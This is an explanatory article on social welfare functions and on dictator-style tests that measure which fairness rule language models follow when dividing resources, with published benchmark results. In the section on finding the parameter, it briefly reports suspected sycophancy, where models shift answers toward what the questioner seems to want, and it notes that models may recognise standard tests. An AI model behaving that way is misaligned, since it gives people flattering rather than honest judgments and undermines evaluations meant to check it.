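# Steering language models to a specified social welfare function

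## Social welfare functions and what they rank

Suppose an agent built on a language model has to divide something among people, such as a training budget, hours on a shared machine, or places on a course, and its prompt says "be fair". That could mean giving everyone the same amount, giving most to whoever gains most from it, or giving most to whoever would otherwise end up worst off. These can be very different divisions. Economists use a social welfare function to specify which one they mean.

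An allocation is a list of who gets how much. A welfare level is a number for how well off one person is under an allocation. A social welfare function takes everyone's welfare levels and returns a single number, and the allocation with the highest number ranks first. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example where the choice of function matters. One action leaves two people at welfare levels (3, 0), and another leaves them at (1, 1). A function that adds up the levels ranks the first action higher, 3 to 2, while a function that takes the lowest level ranks the second higher, 1 to 0.

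The levels need not measure happiness in general. Moulin's textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism* fits the measure to the problem, using distance when a town is siting a post office and vitamins when someone is sharing out fruit. The strong assumption is that only the levels count. If each person has the same level under two allocations, the allocations rank equal, whatever people received and however the division came about. The approach also needs levels that can be compared between people, which is a hard problem itself. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, without any such comparison, no function can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, as a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out.

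### The power-mean family

Most of the work on steering and measuring these trade-offs stays inside one family of functions, which has a single adjustable exponent, the inequality parameter rho:

W = ( (u₁^rho + u₂^rho + … + uₙ^rho) / n )^(1/rho)

Here n is the number of people and u₁ to uₙ are their welfare levels, all positive. The function raises each level to the power rho, averages the results, and takes the rho-th root of that average. Lower values of rho give more weight to the people with the lowest levels. Three values of rho have names.

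- At rho = 1 the powers do nothing and W is the average level. For a fixed group of people, ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the sum, and this is utilitarian welfare.
- At rho = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so one takes the limit. When rho is small, u^rho is close to 1 + rho × log u. The average is then close to 1 + rho × (the average of log u), and raising that to the power 1/rho gives, in the limit, e to the power of the average log. That is the nth root of the product of the levels. Nash welfare ranks outcomes by this product.
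- As rho falls towards minus infinity, the lowest level takes over. For two people at levels 1 and 2, W is about 1.07 at rho = −10 and about 1.007 at rho = −100, and the limit is 1. Ranking by the lowest level is maximin welfare, which many papers call egalitarian or Rawlsian.

*Optimal Voting* (2026) applies the power-mean family to elections, and *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe how language models of 2024 and 2025 weigh harms. The scale runs the other way for harms. A value of 1 is still utilitarian, but the egalitarian end is at plus infinity, where only the largest harm counts.

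Moulin derives this family from a few requirements. People who are equally well off under both allocations should not affect the comparison. If the ranking also treats everyone alike and has no sudden jumps, W must be equivalent to a sum of the same function g applied to each person's level. Multiplying everyone's welfare by a common factor should not change the ranking either, so g must be a power or a logarithm. Finally, the Pigou-Dalton principle requires that W never fall when a transfer of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one narrows the gap and keeps the total the same. This rules out every rho above 1. With rho = 2, for instance, levels of (2, 0) would score above (1, 1).

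The first requirement seems the easiest to dispute. Someone who thinks a person's rank in the group matters will reject it, because rank depends on everyone else's level, including that of people the decision does not affect.

Maximin is a borderline member of the family. Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018) point out in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* that it is only weakly monotonic, because raising the welfare of anyone but the worst-off person does not change the minimum. The usual fix is leximin, which compares the lowest welfare levels first and moves on to the second lowest only when those tie. Shenoy and Martin trace this worst-off-first ordering to the philosopher John Rawls.

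### One hundred units and two people

Two people share 100 units of a resource. Person A turns each unit into 3 units of welfare, and person B turns each into 1. If A gets x units, B gets 100 − x, and their welfare levels are 3x and 100 − x.

For rho between 0 and 1, the best allocation is the one that maximises (3x)^rho + (100 − x)^rho. (For negative rho, W is highest where that sum is lowest, but the condition on the slope is the same.) Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

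3^rho × x^(rho − 1) = (100 − x)^(rho − 1)

and collecting the terms in x on one side gives

x / (100 − x) = 3^(rho / (1 − rho))

The formula does not work at rho = 1, where total welfare is simply 3x + (100 − x) = 100 + 2x. Each unit moved from B to A adds 2, so total welfare is highest when A gets everything. The formula gives the other rows of the table.

| rho | Units to A | Units to B | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Total welfare |
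|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| 0 (Nash) | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| −1 | about 37 | about 63 | about 110 | about 63 | about 173 |
| Maximin limit | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

When rho is above zero, A gets more than half of the units because A gets more welfare from each one, but when rho is below zero, A gets less than half because B needs more units to reach a similar level of welfare. Fully equalizing welfare produces half the total welfare of the utilitarian allocation.

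The scale is also very uneven. Lowering rho from 1 to 0 moves 50 units, and lowering it from 0 to minus infinity moves only another 25. At rho = −10, A's share is already about 27, so in this example a very negative rho and true maximin are hard to tell apart from the allocation alone.

The all-or-nothing result at rho = 1 depends heavily on the assumption that welfare rises in proportion to units. If welfare instead grows as the square root of units, each further unit does less good than the last. A then reaches 3√x and B reaches √(100 − x), and the utilitarian split is 90 to 10. Utilitarian welfare can therefore favour spreading resources out, even though it gives no weight to equality of welfare as such.

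### Other things that "fair" can mean

The row for rho = 0 is an even split at any conversion rate, because any positive number put in place of 3 still has a zeroth power of 1. Goel and colleagues likewise note that when two people benefit unequally from one good, giving them equal amounts maximises Nash welfare and no other function in the family.

But a rule that simply divides by two also gives 50/50, and it uses no information about welfare. An agent that returns 50/50 here might be maximising the product of welfare levels or ignoring the conversion rates, and varying those rates cannot distinguish the two. The two rules give different answers if A already has 60 units of welfare from another source. Nash welfare is then (60 + 3x) × (100 − x), where x is the amount given to A, and it peaks at x = 40, while the even split stays at 50.

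An allocation is envy-free if nobody values another person's share more than their own. In the example, both people want more units, so whoever holds fewer envies the other, and the even split is the only envy-free way to hand out all 100. The maximin split is not envy-free, because A gets 75 in welfare from 25 units and would get 225 from B's share. Moulin places envy-freeness outside the welfare approach, because checking it requires comparing what people hold, which the list of welfare levels does not include.

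An allocation is equitable if everyone reaches the same welfare level. In the example, that means giving 25 units to A and 75 to B, so no complete division of the 100 units is both envy-free and equitable. Maximin selects the same division here, but the two criteria can differ because equitability is a yes-or-no test of whether welfare levels are equal, regardless of how high they are. Giving A 5 units and B 15 and discarding the other 80 leaves both people at 15, which is equitable, but maximin ranks it far below 75 each.

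The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a set of numbers is, with 0 for complete equality. It is the average gap between two members of the group, counting every ordered pair including each person with themselves, divided by twice the mean. For two people it cannot exceed 0.5, so work on pairs often doubles it, which gives the gap divided by the total. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), 271 MBA students divided money between pairs of workers, in which the winner of a contest started with $6 and the loser with nothing. The students' first decisions averaged a coefficient of 0.43 when a coin flip had picked the winner and 0.61 when performance had. The paper must be using the doubled version, since 0.61 is above 0.5.

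A Gini coefficient describes an outcome but doesn't rank it against the alternatives, and it doesn't reflect the size of the total. In one of Preuss and colleagues' conditions, each dollar taken from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents. Full equality would then leave the workers with $2 each, compared with $3 each if redistribution were free, but the coefficient is 0 in both cases. The students plainly cared about the loss, since adding the cost raised the average coefficient they chose by 0.21.

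The coefficient also depends on whether it is computed on resources or welfare. In the 100-unit example, on the doubled scale, the even split has a coefficient of 0 in units and 0.5 in welfare, while the maximin split has 0.5 in units and 0 in welfare. Because the coefficient ignores who has what, the 75/25 split at rho = 0.5 has the same coefficient in units as the 25/75 split under maximin.

### Why someone would hold each rule

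The best-known case for the utilitarian rule starts from a person who must choose principles for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argues that this person should maximise expected welfare, which means choosing the highest average welfare if they have an equal chance of being anyone. The obvious worry is the outcome in the top row of the table, where B gets nothing.

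Nash welfare is named after Nash, whose *The Bargaining Problem* deals with two parties who can both gain from an agreement. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) extends the idea to a whole society, starting from a state that is among the worst for everyone. Its main attraction is that the result does not depend on the scale used to record each person's welfare. If the agent records A's rate as 0.3 instead of 3, the utilitarian rule switches from giving A everything to giving A nothing, and maximin raises A's share from 25 to about 77, while the Nash share stays at 50. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) uses this property to compare outcomes of games whose payoffs have no natural common unit. Moulin adds the practical benefit that people cannot change the result by exaggerating or playing down how intensely they feel.

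A product of welfare levels is also zero whenever one of them is zero. Partly for that reason, *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a product to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to serve both the user's welfare and its own, each defined by scores for things like answer quality and length. *Bentham or Nash?* (Ng, 1981) treats much the same feature as a defect, because a barely noticeable change for someone at a very low level can outweigh enormous changes for others. If two people have welfare levels of 0.01 and 100, raising the first to 0.02 increases the product as much as raising the second to 200.

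The source for maximin is Rawls, who argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves the talents or family they start life with, so an unequal arrangement must work out best for the people at the bottom of it. Harsanyi objects that this would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is well off or in good health. He also takes Rawls to be relying on a rule for choice under uncertainty, roughly "assume the worst", which he considers a bad rule. This second objection may fail, because Rawls had already said in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that his reasons for maximin as a standard of equity are independent of that rule.

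People may not need to pick one rule for every purpose. Moulin imagines people who share a radio with five stations, each of whom likes exactly one. The utilitarian rule is to play the most popular station all day. Maximin gives each station a fifth of the time, and Nash welfare gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans. If the stations play music, Moulin finds the proportional division sensible. If the listeners are far from home and each station carries the news from one town, he prefers equal time. If the stations were instead sinking boats, with time to help only one, he doubts that anyone would hesitate to help the fullest.

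## How a dictator test shows which function a model acts on

Someone who wants to know which welfare function a model follows could just ask, but a model may describe maximin correctly and still divide things some other way. A dictator test looks at the divisions. The model alone decides who gets what and the recipients cannot respond, so guesses about what they would accept play no part. The function that best explains the choices is the model's revealed function. ("Dictator test" is only a description here. The "dictatorship test" of theoretical computer science, as in *An Improved Dictatorship Test with Perfect Completeness*, is unrelated and checks whether a function depends on exactly one of its variables.)

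### From the dictator game to language models

In the dictator game, an economics experiment, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to someone else, who has to accept that amount. A person who cared only about money would keep everything, but experiments by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) and others showed that many people don't. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports that the amounts people give cluster at zero and at half.

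It's hard to learn much more from a game in which each dollar given up becomes a dollar received, so Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied the price of giving in *Giving According to GARP*. If someone gives more when the recipient gets more for each dollar given up, that is some evidence that they care about the total as well as about equality. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin instead had subjects choose between fixed divisions, and found that they cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially low ones, than about narrowing gaps.

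*General Social Agents* (2025) ran six of Charness and Rabin's games on agents built from language models. Some agents had adjustable settings for efficiency, self-interest and dislike of inequality. Others had preferences about taxidermy, swimming and a television show, and their answers give some idea of the effect of an irrelevant persona.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected enough choices from each person to fit a separate function to each. They also added a three-person version of the test, which separates how people trade off their own payoff against others' from how they trade off payoffs between other people. Only the second trade-off matters for an agent that allocates things among people.

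### Why the chooser should get nothing

Suppose that person A in the 100-unit example also chooses how to divide the resource. A gets 3 units of welfare from each unit of the resource, B gets 1, and A keeps all 100 units. Both a utilitarian and a selfish person would make that choice.

One way to handle this is to put a weight on the chooser's own payoff. In the function that Fisman and colleagues used, which *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) also applies, a parameter alpha captures selfishness and rho captures the trade-off between the two payoffs. An alpha of 0.5 is even-handed and an alpha of 1 is entirely selfish. If x is the number of units A keeps, the best division satisfies

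x / (100 − x) = (alpha / (1 − alpha))^(1 / (1 − rho)) × 3^(rho / (1 − rho))

If A keeps 75 units, that fits both an even-handed chooser with rho = 0.5 and a fairly selfish one with alpha = 0.75 and rho = 0. Swapping the conversion rates distinguishes them. The even-handed chooser then keeps only 25 units, because B now gets more from each unit, while the selfish one still keeps 75.

More questions help, but only if the formula's functional form is right. This is why Preuss and colleagues object to designs in which the person choosing has a stake. They also point out that people use inefficiency as an excuse for selfishness. Someone who shares when sharing wastes no money and stops when it does may care about the total payoff, or may just have wanted a reason to stop. The formula treats both motives as a preference for efficiency, so it may overstate that preference in more selfish people.

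In their own experiment, MBA students divide money between workers. This avoids the problem because the students get nothing from the division, which makes them impartial allocators. The experimenters actually carry out one of each student's decisions.

The same data show how a test can reveal that no welfare function fits. The students accepted more inequality when performance had decided the winner than when a coin flip had, even though the same money was available. No single value of rho can produce both results, because a welfare function depends only on how much each person ends up with.

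The stake is a bit odd for a language model, since nobody pays the model. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, ran the version with a stake on open-weight models such as Gemma 3 and Phi 4, and the share a model "keeps" is probably best read as role-play. But even a fictional stake can matter. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, used the impartial design with four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and all four changed their allocations when the prompt made the model one of the recipients.

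*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) also makes the model an outside allocator. The model assigns tasks to recipients who produce different returns, and the benchmark records the total return on investment and the Gini coefficient. These two measures show where an outcome falls on the trade-off between efficiency and equality, but not which function produced it.

### Reading rho from a split

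With an impartial allocator, the formula for the 100-unit example, x / (100 − x) = 3^(rho / (1 − rho)), also runs backwards. Write R for the ratio on the left. Taking logarithms gives log R = (rho / (1 − rho)) × log 3, and solving for rho gives

rho = log R / (log R + log 3)

If a model gives A 60 units, R is 1.5 and rho comes out at about 0.27. Other splits give these values:

| Units to A | Implied rho |
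|---|---|
| 99 | 0.81 |
| 90 | 0.67 |
| 75 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.58 |
| 30 | −3.4 |
| 27 | −9.6 |
| 26 | −20 |
| 25 | maximin limit |

At both ends of the scale, large differences in rho barely change the allocation. At the low end, moving a single unit takes the implied rho from about −10 to about −20, and at the high end, all values between 0.81 and 1 fall within the last unit. A model that tends to give round numbers and answers 25 where the exact answer is 27 would appear to follow maximin. Handing out 10,000 units instead of 100 helps at both ends, if the model can do the arithmetic. Bringing the conversion rates closer together also helps at the utilitarian end. With rates of 1.1 and 1, a rho of 0.9 gives A about 70 units, while a rho of 1 still gives A all 100.

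If A receives fewer than 25 units, the formula does not give a valid rho. At 20 units, for example, it gives 4.8, but rho can be at most 1. A is then worse off than B despite getting more from each unit, so moving units to A would raise both the total and the minimum. No permitted rho selects that split, so the sensible conclusion is that the model is doing something else.

Equal conversion rates are the worst choice for estimating rho. If both people get 1 unit of welfare per unit received, the 3 in the formula becomes 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so every rho below 1 selects a 50/50 split. When rho is exactly 1, every complete split has the same total welfare, so 50/50 fits that too. Solving the formula for rho then gives zero divided by zero. Even repeated even splits of $100 between two people with identical needs therefore provide no information about a model's rho.

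The test also relies on the model taking welfare to be proportional to units. If welfare instead grows with the square root of units, as in the earlier variation, a utilitarian gives A 90 units. An experimenter who assumed proportionality would infer a rho of 0.67 from the same split. Stating the welfare numbers in the prompt reduces the risk of this misreading, but a model might still assume that extra money does less good for someone who already has a lot.

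### What one choice rules out

Many allocation problems involve goods that can't be split. Hosseini and Khanna give an example with three goods worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to the other. Giving the first person the first and third goods yields welfare levels of (80, 40), which has the highest possible total. Giving that person only the first good yields (45, 65), which has the highest possible minimum. Every other complete allocation has a lower minimum than (45, 65) and no higher total, so one of these two is optimal for every rho of 1 or less.

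A model that picks (80, 40) might look utilitarian. But Nash welfare picks it too, since 80 × 40 is 3,200 and 45 × 65 is 2,925. At rho = −1 the comparison is between sums of reciprocals, where the lower sum wins:

1/80 + 1/40 = 0.0375 and 1/45 + 1/65 ≈ 0.0376

So (80, 40) still wins narrowly. The two options tie at a rho of about −1.07, and (45, 65) wins only below that. Choosing (80, 40) is therefore evidence against maximin, but it doesn't distinguish utilitarian welfare from Nash welfare or from moderately egalitarian rules.

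The rho at which two options tie depends on the pair. If (50, 65) replaces (45, 65), the utilitarian rule still ranks (80, 40) higher, by 120 to 115, but Nash welfare now ranks (50, 65) higher, by 3,250 to 3,200. The tie is at a rho of about 0.15. Someone who chooses (80, 40) over (45, 65) but (50, 65) over (80, 40) has a rho between −1.07 and 0.15, assuming a member of the family describes their choices. Testing enough pairs like these will narrow that range to any desired precision.

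### Consistency and noise

That assumption is worth checking before fitting anything. The "GARP" in Andreoni and Miller's title is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which rules out certain contradictions between choices. Suppose an allocator gives A 20 units and B 80 when A has the better conversion rate, producing welfare levels of (60, 80). With the rates swapped, the allocator gives A 80 units and B 20, producing (80, 60). In each situation, the allocator could have produced the other outcome and used the roughly 13 units left over to make both people better off than in that outcome. No function that rises with both people's welfare can explain the two choices together.

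Andreoni and Miller found that over 98 percent of their subjects made choices consistent with such a function. Consistency means that some function explains the choices, but the allocator might still be ignoring the function in its prompt. An allocator who always splits the units evenly passes the test, and so does one who always gives everything to A.

Models also don't always answer the same way twice, so an estimate of rho has to account for noise. In a logit model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in W multiplied by a sensitivity parameter, usually called lambda. When lambda is 0, the language model is equally likely to choose either option, and when lambda is high, it nearly always chooses the one with the higher W. The analyst then finds the values of rho and lambda that make the observed choices most probable.

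Suppose a model chooses (80, 40) over (45, 65) in 90 out of 100 runs. The log-odds of that choice are the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Under utilitarian welfare, the two options have W values of 60 and 55, so lambda is about 0.44. Under Nash welfare, the values are about 56.6 and 54.1, so lambda is about 0.88. Both functions fit the result perfectly, and repeating the same question wouldn't change that. But with these values of lambda, they give different predictions for (80, 40) against (50, 65). The utilitarian version predicts that the model will choose (80, 40) in 75 percent of runs, and the Nash version predicts about 40 percent.

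Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a language model fits the logit model unusually well. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula of the same form as the logit model's. If a model has to answer with a single letter, a researcher with access to its weights can read the strength of its preference directly from the scores. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimate it from repeated samples. A one-token answer leaves no room for written reasoning, so the results may not carry over to an agent that reasons through a problem before answering.

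Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments. These choices involve risk rather than distribution, but the same checks would work for either. The models ranked options consistently and avoided plainly worse ones, but they were much worse at ignoring irrelevant features. Moving an option to another position in the menu could change how strongly a model preferred it, and so could adding a third option that nobody should choose. Buchanan and Foster note that this mostly affects the strength of preference and changes actual choices only when a model is close to indifferent. That is a problem for measuring rho, because choices near indifference are the most informative.

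A model could also weigh people's welfare as instructed and still make a systematic arithmetic mistake, so an odd choice may reflect neither a preference nor random noise.

### Finding the parameter with few questions

Becquey and colleagues search for a parameter, p, by choosing each question based on the previous answers. Because the questions concern harms, p runs from 1 at the utilitarian end to infinity at the egalitarian end. Each question offers two outcomes, one better under low values of p and the other better under high values. The answer rules out part of the remaining range, and the next question splits what is left.

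A range that goes to infinity has no midpoint to split at, so Becquey and colleagues measure the distance between two values of p by the largest difference in the scores the two values produce for any one outcome. With two equally weighted groups, p = 1 and p = 2 are about 0.21 apart, while p = 10 and p = infinity are about 0.07 apart. This measure deals with the same kind of compression that makes very negative values of rho hard to tell apart.

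The search needed at most 10 questions on average, and never more than 25, to come within 0.0001 on that measure. Becquey and colleagues ran it on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, with sampling randomness turned off, and did 100 runs from each end of the range.

The results depended heavily on where the search started. In a disaster-relief scenario, searches that began at p = 1 ended at roughly utilitarian values for all four models, while searches that began at infinity ended at more egalitarian ones. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 were also more utilitarian than Llama 4 in this scenario. But if a model's p depends on where the search began, it's unclear whether the model has a stable p. Becquey and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user seems to want, and suggest mixing in random dilemmas to reduce the influence of the first ones.

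Part of the trouble may come from the search method. Each question covers only the range left open by earlier answers, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. The search will therefore return a value of p even for a model that answers at random. If an early answer is wrong, the search permanently discards the correct part of the range. Starting from both ends exposed the problem here. A fixed set of questions in random order would take longer but could reveal contradictions.

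### Four criteria for successful steering

An estimate of the revealed function can be used to check whether a prompt has steered the model to the specified one. Steering succeeds if the model's choices move in the right direction and by the right amount, rewording the task doesn't change them, and the shift carries over to new tasks.

Checking whether a prompt moves a model's split toward the specified function requires measuring the split without the prompt too. If a model splits the 100 units evenly by default, and still does so after a prompt that specifies Nash welfare, the prompt may have had no effect. Testing functions that favor splits on either side of the default is more informative, because a utilitarian prompt should raise A's share and a maximin prompt should lower it.

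A model's error can be measured in units, in rho or in W, and these measures can rank models differently. Suppose the prompt specifies rho = 0.5, so that A should get 75 units. One model gives A 60 and another gives A 90, so both are 15 units off. The split that gives A 90 implies a rho of 0.67, which is closer to 0.5 than the 0.27 implied by the other split. But the model that gives A 60 does better under the specified function, with a W of about 97.4 out of a possible 100, compared with 96.0. The loss in W is probably the most useful measure, since it reflects how much an error matters under that function. Its weakness is that a model can score well on questions where every option is nearly as good as the best one.

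Rewording means any change that leaves everyone's welfare under each option the same, such as swapping the names, reordering the options, or calling the units hours instead of dollars. Such changes can affect people's choices. Capraro and colleagues describe a game in which someone chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a higher total. People were more likely to choose the high-total option when it was called "more generous", and the equal option when it was called "more fair". A model trained on human writing might well react to the same words. But if its prompt specifies a function, that function determines which option it should choose, whatever the labels are.

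Transfer matters partly because a model may recognise the test. Cook and colleagues found signs in models' written reasoning that the models drew on the economics literature when a task resembled a standard experiment. Good behaviour in a textbook game is then weak evidence of how a model will behave in an unfamiliar allocation problem.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, from the dictator game and tests whether it transfers to other games. In a trust game, where an investor sends money that the other player may or may not repay, the vector raised average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the endowment, and reversing it cut investment to 2.8 percent. An investor might send more out of generosity or in hope of a return, so it's not certain that the same value carried over.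 The study also applies the vector to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers and no social content, which helps check whether it simply produces different numbers.

Other evidence on transfer is less encouraging. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 24 preference profiles and measured their resulting preferences with 15 established tests. The measured preferences did not consistently predict what the models did in three social dilemmas, although estimates from one dilemma had some value for predicting choices in the others. Social dilemmas are a demanding test of transfer because choices also depend on what the other players might do. Moving from dividing money to dividing machine time would be a less demanding test.

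### Steerability and malleability

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark based on a formal definition of steerability for personas. With a welfare function, the target can be a number, so steerability here means how closely the revealed function matches the specified one. Malleability means how far a model's allocations move under framing or pressure, whether or not they move towards any target.

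The effect of a change in wording is easy to mistake for the effect of naming a welfare function. Suppose a model gives A 50 of the 100 units by default and 80 after a prompt that specifies utilitarian welfare. The move is in the right direction, though 20 units short. But if the model also gives A 80 when the prompt describes the same decision as a currency exchange and names no principle, the utilitarian instruction may have had no more effect than any other change in wording. A test therefore needs prompts that change the wording without naming a target, as well as prompts that name one.

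Cook and colleagues call their models' preferences malleable, partly because hiding the social context of a task moved the models towards maximising their own payoff. The result supports that claim, but those prompts specified no welfare function, so it doesn't show whether the same models would have followed one if a prompt had specified it.

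## How models divide resources by default, and how easily the default moves

A prompt that specifies a welfare function competes with the model's default way of dividing resources, so it helps to know that default. Researchers have measured it in several ways, with results that seem to conflict. Models acting as mayors of a simulated town gave some workers far more tasks than others. In a game where the model could keep a pot of money, most models offered the other player about half. Models told to divide goods "fairly" put total value ahead of equality, and models judging their own share of treasure rejected divisions that most people accepted.

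### Assigning work in a simulated town

The mayor comes from the benchmark in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*. The model is prompted to assign tasks to twelve members "fairly and efficiently". The members are smaller language models, and the tasks are maths problems and questions that require combining several facts. The chosen member earns a commission for each assignment, even if it fails the task. The model can then give the failed task to another member. The researchers ran 63 sequences of 50 tasks, with roughly 100 rounds in each.

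The benchmark measures fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member received. It measures efficiency as return on investment (ROI), the number of correct answers divided by total cost. A member costs more if its answers take longer to generate. The final score is fairness multiplied by ROI. The model sees the ROI, the Gini coefficient and each member's record as it assigns tasks.

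| Allocator | Score | Fairness | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equal-tasks rule* | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| *Efficiency rule* | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.04 | 0.531 | 59.38 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.48 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 28.06 | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.98 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| *Random assignment* | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
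| GPT-4.1 | 27.59 | 0.483 | 61.65 |
| Grok 4 | 22.20 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.20 | 0.438 | 61.27 |
| o3 | 21.69 | 0.433 | 52.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.66 | 0.444 | 46.79 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| *Top-six rule* | 17.01 | 0.534 | 34.25 |

All 20 models are 2025 versions, and the table omits nine that scored between 22.68 and 26.83. The rows in italics are simple baselines. The equal-tasks rule picks whoever has had the fewest tasks, the efficiency rule picks from the few members with the best ROI so far, and the top-six rule picks from the best six. (The scores aren't exact products of the two columns, probably because the researchers averaged over sequences.)

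If k of the twelve members share all the tasks equally and the others get none, the Gini coefficient is 1 − k/12 and the score in the fairness column is k/12. DeepSeek-V3-0324's 0.594 is therefore about the score that seven members sharing all the tasks equally would produce, and GPT-5's 0.415 is about the score for five.

General chat ability doesn't seem to help. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on Arena, a leaderboard of chat ability, but came 13th and 19th here.

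### Whether the mayors are utilitarian

The paper concludes that most models have a strong utilitarian default and accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity. Every model was less equal than random assignment, but their low efficiency casts doubt on the claim that they were trading equality for productivity. The models reached an ROI of between 35 and 69, while the efficiency rule reached 122. GPT-5 had the least equal allocations of all 20 models and also the second-lowest ROI. Grok 4 was both less equal and less efficient than the equal-tasks rule, which is a simple rotation.

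One possible explanation is that the models were trying to be efficient and doing it badly. The prompt introduces each member with a row of benchmark scores, which show ability but not cost, and ROI depends on both. The researchers checked whether each model's task assignments followed those initial scores or the ROI that members went on to achieve. For Grok 4, the correlation was 0.88 with the initial scores and only 0.26 with achieved ROI. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.80. Grok 4 seems to have kept relying on the initial scores even after seeing how members performed. That could be a mistaken attempt at efficiency or a view that better-qualified members deserve more, and the task counts alone can't distinguish the two.

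"Utilitarian" is also an odd word for the behaviour. The benchmark defines a member's welfare as the number of tasks it receives, so an assignment adds one commission to total welfare whoever gets it. A failed task adds an extra one, because the next member to try it earns a commission too. A mayor who cared only about the sum of the members' welfare would therefore have no reason to favour the most productive ones. ROI measures what the town gets for its money, which the benchmark doesn't count as anybody's welfare. "Output-focused" would be a better label, though it also fits GPT-5 and Grok 4 poorly.

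The score itself contains a value judgment, because someone has to choose how much weight fairness gets relative to ROI, and no measurement can settle that choice. The score multiplies the two, which the paper defends on the grounds that the product heavily penalises a one-sided strategy. Yet the two most one-sided rules in the table outscored every model, and random assignment outscored 15 of the 20. If the score were fairness squared times ROI, the averages in the table would put the efficiency rule roughly level with GPT-5 in last place.

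Even with the exponent fixed, the ranking of the top models looks unreliable. A more detailed table in the same paper lists Claude Sonnet 4's baseline score as 30.22 instead of 27.98, which would move it from fifth place to first.

### Splitting money and dividing goods

Cook and colleagues found what looks like the opposite tendency in a dictator game with a stake, in which player A offers player B a share of a pot and keeps everything if B refuses. When the prompt described the game in the third person and told the model to be player A, eight of the ten models offered between 44 and 54 percent on average. The other two, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, offered nothing or almost nothing. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

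To compare the models with people, Cook and colleagues fitted a formula for inequality aversion based on work by the economists Fehr and Schmidt:

v(p) = (1 − p) − a × max(1 − 2p, 0) − b × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share A keeps. The weight *a* sets the penalty when A ends up with more than B, and *b* sets the penalty when A ends up with less. After conversion from logarithms, the estimates of *a* are between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every model except Maverick and Gemma 3. Maverick's is about 0.17, and Gemma 3's could not be estimated because it always answered zero. Cook and colleagues take a human average of about 0.42 from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) and conclude that most models are more averse to inequality than people are.

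The direction of that comparison is more reliable than its size. For offers below half, v changes by 2a − 1 for each unit of p, so the best offer is half when a is above 0.5 and zero when a is below it. Above half, v always falls, by 1 + 2b per unit. The statistical model divides both slopes by a noise parameter s, and a language model's choices depend only on the results, (2a − 1)/s and (1 + 2b)/s. The choices can therefore determine these two numbers, but not the three unknowns a, b and s. For example, a = 1.5, b = 1 and s = 0.4 predict the same behaviour as a = 1, b = 0.25 and s = 0.2. If a language model's offers cluster at half, a is above 0.5 and so above the human average, but the offers don't determine how far above.

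Some of the even splits may also come from confusion about the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal would have left player A with the whole pot. Gemma 3 also wrote about getting its offer accepted, but concluded that it should offer as little as possible.

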